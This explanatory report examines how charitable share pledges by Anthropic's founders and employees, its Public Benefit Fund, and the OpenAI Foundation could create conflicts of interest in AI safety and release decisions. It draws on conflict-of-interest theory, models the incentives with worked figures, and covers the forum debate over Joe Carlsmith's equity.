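# Conflicts of interest when AI companies and their staff commit shares to charity

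## What is a conflict of interest, and why would a gift to charity create one?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have unusually close ties to charity. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees have promised to give away shares in the company, and a nonprofit owns part of OpenAI. The two companies also decide whether their new AI models are safe enough to release. People who make a judgment like that on behalf of others have a conflict of interest if something else they care about, such as money, risks biasing it.

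An executive who owns shares in her company gets richer when the price rises, so she has a reason to play down a danger that would make it fall. If she has promised the shares to a charity that hands out malaria nets, somebody else gets the money. Critics argue that she may still have a conflict, because the charity receives more when the price is higher and she may care a good deal about that. They also say that some of the money will probably go to groups that test, study or criticise AI companies, and that those groups may then hesitate to offend their donors.

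Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they intend to give away most of their equity (ownership of part of a company, held as shares or rights to shares). Employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches with more, and Anthropic has put a further block into a fund for public-benefit spending. At OpenAI, the shareholder is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which also appoints the for-profit company's board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's founders were interested in giving long before they had the money. In KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which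 charitable causes could do the most good.

### Primary and secondary interests

The usual modern account of conflict of interest began in medicine, when the political philosopher Dennis Thompson published *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body on health, drew on Thompson's work for its 2009 definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives that definition as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest.

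The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or the integrity of the research for a researcher. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends, family or colleagues. Thompson (2009) writes in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Conflict rules focus on money because it is easier to count, not because it corrupts more. For an AI company's employee who decides whether a model is safe to release, the primary interest is the safety of the people it could harm, and the value of her shares is a secondary interest.

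She can have a conflict of interest even if the money doesn't go to her. The OECD (2003), an association of mostly wealthy countries, states in its guidelines for public officials that a private interest need not be financial or bring direct personal benefit, and it lists ties to non-profit organisations among its examples. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest*, a short glossary entry, also counts ideological interests. By either standard, wanting a favourite charity to be well funded can be a secondary interest, though perhaps a milder one. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought that payments to an individual generally cause more concern than payments to an institution that spends the money under oversight.

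The committee used the term "conflict of obligation" for cases in which both interests have a plausible claim to be primary. Its example is a doctor who must choose between keeping a contagious patient's secret and protecting someone the patient might infect. Release decisions by an employee who has promised shares to charity do not fit that description well, even if saving children from malaria is as worthy as making AI safe. Other people rely on her to judge whether the model is safe, and nobody hired her so that she could pay for malaria nets.

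A conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation, and it exists whether or not it affects the person's decisions. Thompson thinks it is beside the point when doctors protest, as they often do, that they would never let money influence them. Outsiders can rarely work out a person's motives, any investigation thorough enough to try would be intrusive, and decision-makers themselves "are not always fully aware of their motivations". Many of the people affected also cannot assess the decisions themselves, as some decision-makers ask the public to do instead of looking at their finances. Experts who can assess them may manage it only after the damage, which could be much too late for an AI model capable of serious harm.

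### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

The OECD's guidelines distinguish three situations. An official has an actual conflict if her private interests could improperly influence the duties she now holds. She has a potential conflict if they would clash with duties she might take on later. The conflict is only apparent if her interests look as though they could influence her work but in fact could not. (In slides from July 2026, the OECD (2026) calls this last kind "perceived", and asks what a reasonable observer could think.)

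Suppose an Anthropic employee has pledged shares to charity. If she helps decide whether to release a model, her conflict is actual. If she runs payroll but may join the release team next year, it is potential. If she sold all her shares long ago and donated the proceeds, but outsiders believe she still holds them, it is apparent.

Thompson and the Institute's committee both dislike the contrast between actual and apparent conflicts because it encourages people to think that no real conflict exists until somebody misbehaves. Once money has distorted a judgment, the offence is a different one, which Thompson calls "emphatically the victory of the wrong interest". The OECD agrees on this point and classes such cases as misconduct or abuse of office, so they disagree less than it seems. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin complains in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the concept had a clear,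 agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute reworked it.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson and the committee measure by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to a typical income in the profession, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The harm is worse when the primary interest matters more, when the decision affects more people, and when nobody independent reviews it. AI companies themselves describe the possible harm as severe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology.

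A severe conflict does not always call for a ban. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment, but whose help in designing the trial may be the only way to get valid results. Archon Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, also warn that conflict rules can miss cases that deserve regulation or cover harmless ones. In one of their examples, related by Harvard's Ash Center, an education economist could not work on federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, still had a student loan. A rule against any investment linked to AI would similarly be too broad, since ordinary pension funds hold shares in technology companies.

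### Shares, lockups and other terms

A share is a slice of a company's ownership. Its price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, so news that lowers those expectations tends to lower the price. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, only after a set period of work. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the news site Axios that the wait there is six months (*Scoop*, 2026).

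In an initial public offering, a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and anyone can then trade them on an exchange. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering on 18 November 2026, at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. The company sold about 956 million of the shares and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million or so, with each seller keeping the money from its own shares.

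Most existing shareholders must wait to sell their shares after an offering. This waiting period, called a lockup, lasts up to 180 days for most of them at Anthropic and up to a year for the founders, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Until then, the share price can change a lot while employees still hold the shares they promised to give.

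Even after the lockup, shares may take years to reach a working charity. Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. They cannot take the gift back, but they can later recommend who receives grants from it. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with legal duties beyond profit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI took the same legal form in October 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. Because directors of such companies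 must weigh shareholders' returns, considering profit is part of their job. The secondary interest is only what a director, or a cause the director favours, would gain from a higher share price. Anthropic treats such gains as a risk to guard against, since it gave the power to choose most of its board to trustees who are meant to be "financially disinterested".

### The decisions at stake

Safety often costs money, most obviously when a company delays a release. *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a June 2026 article from the news outlet SAN, describes what might happen if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. Analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if the company believed it had made the right decision.

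Safeguards take staff and computing power that could otherwise bring in revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. This is one critic's reading of a document for investors. It illustrates the pressure that investors can put on safety spending, but it does not show that Anthropic spends too little.

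A person who reports a danger can lose money by doing so. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over the risks of AI, after four months at the company and two months before any equity vested. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the equity made the warning more credible, although Coxon still held equity in a previous employer, OpenAI, and had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety.

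A company's motives are harder to infer from the laws it supports. Anthropic drafted an AI bill that leaked in 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he was unsure it was better than no bill. Yet in the same year Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. An outsider could attribute these choices to public spirit or to self-interest, and this kind of ambiguity is why Thompson looks at circumstances rather than motives.

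A company may also have to choose who checks its work, and a lenient reviewer costs it less than a strict one. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the new version recommends that leading AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

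### Three routes from a gift to a conflict

*Decision-makers may still want the price to rise.* Anthropic's donors have mostly promised shares, or a percentage of their holdings, rather than a fixed sum. A thousand shares were worth $111,500 when trading opened on 19 November 2026 and $87,640 at the close on 23 November. Unlike someone who had promised a charity $80,000 in cash, someone who had promised the thousand shares would have reason to mind the drop for the charity's sake, and the more she believed in the cause, the more she might mind. Most donors will also keep some shares, so giving reduces their personal financial interest but does not remove it.

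*A charity that owns shares may need the company to grow.* A charity that sells donated shares at once has no further stake in the company, but if it keeps them, how much it can give away depends on how well the company does. This matters most when the charity also has power over the company, as the OpenAI Foundation does through its right to appoint the board. Slowing the company down might serve safety but leave the foundation less to spend on everything else it supports. However, a charitable owner could also use its control to hold the company back, since it has no private shareholders of its own to enrich.

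*Watchdogs may come to depend on the gifts.* Here the judgment at risk is that of an outside reviewer, whose primary interest is an honest finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's revised policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might review it. Even if a donor asks for nothing in return, a group that hopes for another grant can guess which findings would be unwelcome. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. But he was "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff spending their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than most donors would.

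Some groups already restrict whose money they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". That wording would allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, but METR says that in practice it has been much stricter and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI systems, does accept money from large AI companies.

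## What has Anthropic promised to give away, and how firm are the promises?

How much a promised gift could sway someone depends partly on how firm the promise is. A founder who can cancel a pledge still owns the shares and could keep the money. An employee who has put her shares in a donor-advised fund can no longer keep the money, though she still influences where it goes. Anthropic also has a third arrangement, in which the shares belong to a company that Anthropic owns.

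| | Founders' pledge | Employees' pledges and match | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80% of about 1.69 billion | Roughly 800 million, most of them from the match | 846.8 million |
| Value at the $83 offer price | $112 billion | About $66 billion | About $70 billion |
| Owner until donated | The founders | The employees, with Anthropic supplying the match | A company wholly owned by Anthropic |
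| Who picks recipients | Each founder | Each employee | Not yet published |
| Can the donor back out? | Yes | Not once a charity has the shares | Depends on rules not yet published |
| When shares can move | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 | Mostly from spring 2027 | No timetable |

The three add up to about $248 billion at the offer price, or roughly a sixth of the company's value. The employees' figure is the least certain, because it rests on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

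### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei set out the founders' giving pledge in a January 2026 essay about AI's risks. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The prospectus repeats the commitment and applies it to 80% of each founder's "personal equity in Anthropic", according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

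The prospectus wording is slightly narrower than the version Fortune (2026) gave in June, which was 80% of the founders' wealth. The difference hardly matters while most of their wealth is in Anthropic shares, but it could matter if a founder later sold many shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere. Under the June wording, 80% of the new investments would still be promised to charity. That is less clear under the prospectus wording, because it doesn't set a date for measuring the equity.

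The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares. In October, Sataua valued them at $79.4 billion, using the price from Anthropic's latest private funding round, or about $59 a share. Three weeks later they were worth $112 billion at the offer price. The founders would keep the other 20%, worth about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. They are not eligible for the donation match, so Anthropic will not add shares to what they give.

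Nobody can enforce the founders' pledges in court. The prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes reports, and leaves open when the founders will give, how much and to whom. A founder could give shares directly to charities, to a private foundation or to a donor-advised fund. Giving to a foundation or fund would fulfill the pledge as soon as the shares were transferred, even if no working charity received anything for years. The founders would keep their joint voting power over the company even after giving away nearly all their shares.

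The phrase "philanthropic causes" is broad. One of the first gifts may go to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children, rather than to the global health and AI safety groups that most people expect the founders to support. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on television that at least one co-founder would donate to the programme within weeks, according to the Associated Press.

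### The employee donation match

Anthropic has offered to match employees' gifts of equity since its early days, but it has made the offer less generous for newer employees. Those who joined by 2024 kept the old terms, under which they can give up to half of their equity grant and the company adds three shares for each one they give. For those who joined later, the company adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter of the grant.

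The change greatly affects how much an employee can direct to charity. Suppose two employees each receive 10,000 shares. The one who joined earlier can give 5,000, and Anthropic adds 15,000, so her chosen charities get 20,000 shares, twice her whole grant. The one who joined later can give 2,500, and Anthropic adds 2,500, so the total is 5,000. At the offer price, the first employee would direct $1.66 million and the second $415,000.

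About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company said in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch used that figure to estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of their own shares and that the match will add $53 billion, at about $95 a share. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the calculation, which implies an average match of about 2.3 to one. Most of the pledged shares would therefore have to qualify for the older, more generous terms.

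Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the $23 billion averages nearly $9 million per participant. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, since early employees tend to hold far more equity than recent recruits. This matters for conflicts of interest because long-serving staff are also more likely to be senior enough to influence safety decisions.

Anthropic pays for the match by issuing new shares, so other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, as each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company. The 550 million reserved shares equal about 3% of the company. If Anthropic issued all of them, an investor who owned 1% beforehand would own about 0.97% afterwards. Accounting rules treat the match as an expense even though no money leaves the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective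 investors included a non-cash expense of this kind.

Outside investors therefore have some reason to dislike the programme, but they bought their shares with notice of it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the match plan was among the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The written plan also makes the match firmer than the founders' pledge, which is only a statement of what seven people intend to do.

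The match comes in Class N shares, which carry the same financial rights as ordinary Class A shares but almost no votes. They generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them like any others. At least two charities have also given up votes they did have. Among the filed contracts, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the charities' shares.

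### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its stock market listing. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The prospectus, published eight days later, records a contribution of 846.8 million shares.

The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first step at $124.50 a share. The fund's 5% was worth about $70 billion at the offer price. At $124.50, that stake would be worth about $105 billion, and the extra 2% would bring the total to about $150 billion, slightly more than double the original value. But the board doesn't have to add anything, so only the first 5% is a commitment.

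Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business entity, and owns all of it. It could instead have set up a 501(c)(3), the standard American form of charity, which must by law use its assets for charitable purposes. Anthropic says the LLC makes it easier to switch between forms of giving. The fund might make large donations to established nonprofits, or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. A charity can also help people directly, but it must follow rules about who may benefit and how.

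However, an LLC gives outsiders less assurance about what will happen to the shares. It can bind itself to a purpose in its founding documents and appoint independent managers, but its legal form requires neither. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not published the full governance terms. On 23 November, Canelakes reported that the company still planned to disclose more about governance and the valuation steps "in the coming months" and had announced no timetable for handing out money. Until Anthropic publishes those terms, outsiders cannot tell who will choose the recipients or whether Anthropic could take the shares back.

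Other shareholders also lose little until the fund gives away the shares or the proceeds from selling them. While a company's subsidiary holds its shares, the company in effect owns part of itself, and its other shareholders indirectly own that part.

Anthropic says that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This restriction applies only to the fund. The company's $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, came from elsewhere, and Anthropic remains free to make more such gifts.

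According to Faisal, Anthropic describes the fund as roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation. Both hold very large blocks of shares in an AI company for public benefit. But the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, while Anthropic owns its fund, whose Class N shares carry no vote. The fund's managers could hardly overrule Anthropic on safety even if they wanted to.

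Some of Anthropic's other giving is easy to confuse with the fund. Faisal describes a $200 million programme on AI and jobs as the fund's first commitment, but in its announcement Anthropic presents the programme as something it had already promised. In November, Anthropic pledged another $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a spokesperson said that money was not from the fund either.

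### Lockups and donor-advised funds

The lockup lasts until about 17 May 2027 for most holders, though it could end sooner, once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts until 18 November 2027, or until the company reports its third-quarter results, although some of their shares may be released from it in May.

The gifts could change greatly in value before then. Canelakes notes that the stock moved by more than $30 a share in its first three days of trading. A $30 move changes the value of the founders' promised shares alone by about $40 billion.

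Once the lockup ends, donors can make their promises irrevocable by handing over the shares. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, and Anthropic already works with providers, including Daffy. If one employee announces that she will give 1,000 shares to a malaria charity, and a colleague puts 1,000 shares into a donor-advised fund, only the first can decide to keep her shares if the price triples. But she might send them to the charity on the day the lockup ends, while her colleague's could stay in the fund for decades. An American private foundation, in comparison, must generally spend about 5% of its assets each year.

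The irrevocable transfer matters more than the payout for judging conflicts of interest, because after it the donor can no longer get richer from those shares. Her only remaining stake is her wish to see the money do good. The slow payout mainly hurts the people the money is supposed to help, but it also lets the donor influence charities hoping for money for longer.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, already moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. The couple also founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, so although they gave up a private financial interest, they still have an interest in how the money is spent.

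Donations can be paid out gradually even when the donor has chosen a region and a schedule. Anthropic pledged $50 million for the Bay Area to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to be spent through 2027. The first grants, to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes, totaled $500,000, or 1% of the pledge.

### How often do billionaires keep such promises?

The closest precedent for the founders' pledge is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signatories publicly promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Like the founders' pledge, it is a moral commitment with no legal force.

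Giving Pledge signatories have a poor record so far. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy, examined 22 deceased signatories in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) and found that eight had given away at least half of their wealth. Among the original American signatories still alive, it found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had done so.

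The first of these figures is more informative, because living signatories still have time to give and can do so by will. Of the 22 signatories who had died, only a little over a third had kept their promise. That is a small group, though, and those who fell short may have given away a great deal. Someone whose fortune doubles after signing can make very large gifts and still end up further from the target.

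The same thing could happen to Anthropic's founders, though their pledge has one advantage. Because they promised a percentage of their shares, they can give away the shares themselves rather than find more cash each time the price rises. They have also promised more, 80% rather than half, in a document that investors and journalists will keep reading. But the document says they may change their minds, so an investor could hardly claim to have been misled if they did.

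Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act more urgently because of the sense of peril and promise around the technology. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, says people who work in AI "are giving now". Daffy sells donor-advised funds to those people, so Nash sees their behaviour at first hand but also has a reason to be upbeat about it.

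Even willing donors may find it hard to give away so much. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a group that matches donors with scientific projects, points out that having charitable money doesn't make it easy to spend well. The founders would have to give away about $11 billion a year to use up $112 billion in a decade, and more if the shares kept rising.

Some charities have started to prepare anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more recipients with the mobile phones they need to receive payments. Others are more wary because of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was one of effective altruism's main funders until his business collapsed and he went to prison for fraud. The Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. Its head,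 Cameron Meyer Shorb, says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any single donor.

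## Does promising shares to charity weaken the incentive to raise their value?

An owner who promises shares to charity would personally lose less if the price fell, and the charity would bear the rest of the loss. So whether she has less reason to protect the price depends on how much she cares about the charity. If her employer adds shares to her gift, she may even have more reason to protect the price than before.

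### A model of the incentive

Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal loss from a fall in the share price in proportion to the fraction pledged, and the charity bears the rest. Suppose she holds shares worth $1 million and has pledged half of them. If a safety decision, such as delaying a release by a few months, lowers the share price by 10%, she loses $50,000 and so does the charity. Without the pledge, she would lose $100,000 herself.

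Let w be how much she values a dollar for the charity relative to a dollar for herself. By her own values, her loss from the delay is xV[(1 − p) + wp]. If w is zero, she doesn't care about the charity, and the pledge halves her incentive to avoid the delay. If w is one, she values both dollars equally, and the pledge makes no difference. If w is above one, the fall in value matters more to her than it would if she kept all the money.

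Rich donors probably have a higher w, because each extra private dollar matters less to them. An extra $50,000 might let a young engineer buy a home sooner, but a billionaire would hardly notice it. A $50,000 donation buys the same number of malaria nets whoever gives it. The people with the most shares, who often also have the most say over safety, may therefore care more about the charity's loss than their own.

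Pledging half of one's shares may also weaken the private incentive to raise their value by less than half. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts about equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, an employee who owns nothing but company shares minds a 10% fall in their price about as much after giving half of them away, since she becomes 10% poorer either way. In practice, most people also have other savings, so a pledge makes the shares a smaller part of their wealth and should weaken the incentive somewhat.

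### Three worked examples

Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, for a total of about $140 billion. If the founders had pledged nothing, a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $14 billion in total. Because they have pledged 80%, it would cost them $2.8 billion and their chosen charities $11.2 billion.

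Each founder would lose about $400 million of the $4 billion they plan to keep. A person can live much the same on $3.6 billion, so the $1.6 billion that each founder's charities would lose would probably matter more to a founder who means to keep the pledge. A founder who secretly meant to revoke it would personally lose the full $2 billion.

The price has already moved by much more than 10%. The founders' pledge gained about $33 billion in value between Sataua's October valuation and the offering, although the founders had promised no more shares. Canelakes calculates that the Public Benefit Fund and the employees' pledges, including the match, lost about $12 billion in the first few days of trading. That is about 2% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

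Suppose an early employee has 100 shares and gives away 50, the most that Anthropic will match. The company adds 150, so she keeps 50 and her charities get 200. If the price falls by 10% from $83, she loses $415 and her charities lose $1,660. Without the pledge she would have lost $830, so the total loss is two and a half times as large. If a newer employee gave 25 of her 100 shares and the company matched them one to one, she would keep 75 and her charities would get 50, so the total loss would be only a quarter larger than without the pledge.

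The table shows how much a fall in the price matters to each of them by their own values, compared with making no pledge. A figure of 1 means the pledge makes no difference.

| Value of a charity dollar, if a private dollar is worth 1 | Founder | Early employee | Newer employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If the company adds m shares for each one given, the pledge leaves the incentive unchanged when w equals 1/(1 + m). That value is 1/4 for the early employee, 1/2 for the newer employee, and 1 for the founders, who get no match.

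Anyone who pledges freely probably values what the charity gets at least as much as what she gives up. When an early employee gives up one share, her charities receive four, and she would have little reason to give if she valued those four less than the one. By her own values, then, at least as much depends on the share price after the pledge as before. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who give mainly for the tax deduction or the admiration of colleagues, since they may care little about how much the charity finally gets. It also assumes that people are biased by whatever they value on reflection. An employee might be more tempted by money for herself than by money for a charity, even if she sincerely prefers that the charity have it.

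The Public Benefit Fund would roughly double in value, from $70 billion to $150 billion, if Anthropic's share price reached the first threshold of $124.50 and the board added another 2% of the company. The fund's existing shares would gain about $35 billion, and the extra 2% would add about $45 billion. That 2% would be about 360 million shares, because the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering implies about 18 billion shares in total, counting those that staff may still receive. These figures assume that the board adds the full 2%, that Anthropic issues no other shares in the meantime, and that the new shares do not affect the price.

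Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer on the fund, quotes the conditions for an addition from Anthropic's prospectus. The shares must have closed above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the final ten days must also exceed it. These conditions make it harder to trigger an addition through a brief jump in the price after good publicity.

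However, the threshold could make a small fall in the share price very expensive for the fund. Suppose the shares have traded at $126 for 85 days, and a safety delay would lower them by 2%, to about $123.50. The existing shares would lose about $2 billion in value. The fund would also miss the extra $45 billion, at least until the price recovered for long enough.

The fund's size can create an incentive only for people who care what the fund can do. The directors are the most obvious candidates, because they decide whether to add shares and, until they approve a governance structure, how the fund spends its money. Anthropic contrasts the arrangement with the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. Unlike executives who receive such awards, the directors gain no personal wealth from the fund.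 But companies make those awards so that executives will want a higher share price, and a director who cared deeply about the fund's work would want one too.

### The debate over Joe Carlsmith's equity

People inside and outside Anthropic argued over these incentives a year before the company went public. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of AI, announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. In the announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that holding equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of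 distorting incentives".

Adam Scholl asked in reply why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking any equity. Scholl thought that someone with a job like Carlsmith's should take the basic precaution of not standing to lose a huge sum if their own evaluation suggested that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally, such people would also sell their shares in other AI companies, though Scholl accepted that this is hard when AI affects so much of the stock market. Employees can usually affect the value of their own company much more than that of other companies, so the conflict there is more severe.

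In an earlier exchange, from *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl told Holden Karnofsky that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development were paused. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He replied that she did not plan to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Voting rights are now a weaker reason to keep the shares, because the founders keep their joint vote even if they give away nearly all of them.

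Carlsmith agreed with Scholl that the conflict was real. He described two ways it could do harm. Equity might bias what an employee believes about a danger, or she might see the danger clearly and still choose what is best for shareholders. He thought refusing equity would help a good deal with both, although someone who depends on a cash salary may also be afraid to make trouble.

But Carlsmith did not want to turn down such a large sum casually. He could donate much of it, and he also listed reasons that had little to do with charity, such as security, freedom to choose his next job and perhaps raising children. His provisional plan was to accept the equity if he stayed long enough to receive it, and to give it up later if his role or the wider situation made the conflict worse. This plan leaves the person who would lose the money to decide when to give it up. Carlsmith also asked whether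 AI companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash, which would spare individuals the choice.

Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's pretraining team, defended keeping the equity. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of it, the most that Anthropic would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. Thomas admitted that making money for charity depend on Anthropic's success creates bias, but argued that one person's shares hardly add to it, since colleagues had pledged far more to similar causes. Even without the shares, Thomas would have had about 99% of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

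The figures for 2026 support this argument. The average participant's pledge, including the match, is roughly 300,000 shares, or about a ten-thousandth of the 3 billion or so that the founders, employees and fund have together committed. Even if only a tenth of the money went to causes that Thomas favours, an average pledge would equal about a thousandth of that amount. However, the argument assumes that people care about a cause equally whoever pays for it, and many donors probably feel more strongly about gifts that they chose and will get credit for.

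If Thomas is right, refusing equity is less of a remedy than Scholl hoped. It removes an employee's private interest, but she still wants the company's wealth to reach good causes, as would someone who never worked there but shares those causes. Charitable pledges could therefore create a conflict of interest even for people who hold no shares.

Thomas also reported arguing inside the company for commercially costly steps without ever thinking about the equity, and said that someone who really cared about its value would work much harder at saving tax. Another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt the claim, but still felt "quite sure" that equity made up "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressures on judgment at Anthropic. This is sincere testimony from one employee, but it is weak evidence because,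 as the commenter said, people can be influenced without noticing.

### Would an altruist also count the harm of a catastrophe?

So far the model has included only the cost of safety. Someone who cares enough about strangers to buy them malaria nets should also care about strangers a dangerous AI model might kill. An ordinary shareholder has less reason to, at least as an investor, because he can lose no more than the value of his shares, however many people the company harms. On this view, a more altruistic owner wants more money for charity but also fears a disaster more, and the fear could easily be the stronger motive.

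Founders who give to save lives should have a much stronger reason to guard against the very worst risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a charity saves one life for every $5,000 and that a safety decision would lower Anthropic's share price by 10%. The founders' charities would lose $11.2 billion, enough to save about 2.2 million lives. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A founder who counted only lives should therefore accept the lower share price if the decision would prevent a chance of extinction greater than about 1 in 3,600.

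For smaller disasters, the same arithmetic can favor releasing a dangerous model. If a model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths. A founder who only counted lives would release it if charity would save 2.2 million lives in return. Most people would find that outrageous, because the victims never agreed to the exchange and rely on the company to keep its product safe. An owner who cared only about her own wealth might be more cautious, since lawsuits would hurt her and she would have no charitable gain to justify the risk.

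Even for extinction, the calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. A founder who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should stop, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should go ahead, and no existing test could show which of them is right. One participant in the forum debate argued similarly that because people can barely measure AI risk, it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous. Altruism is therefore a good safeguard against obvious dangers, but a much weaker one when people with a stake in the outcome can convince themselves there is no danger.

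### Are warnings more credible from someone who owns shares?

An employee with $10 million in shares who calls for a delay is risking her own money. She has more to lose than someone with no shares who gives the same warning, so listeners have reason to take her seriously. A commenter in the Carlsmith debate thought this credibility would help most inside the company, where she can tell colleagues that the delay would hurt her equity as much as theirs.

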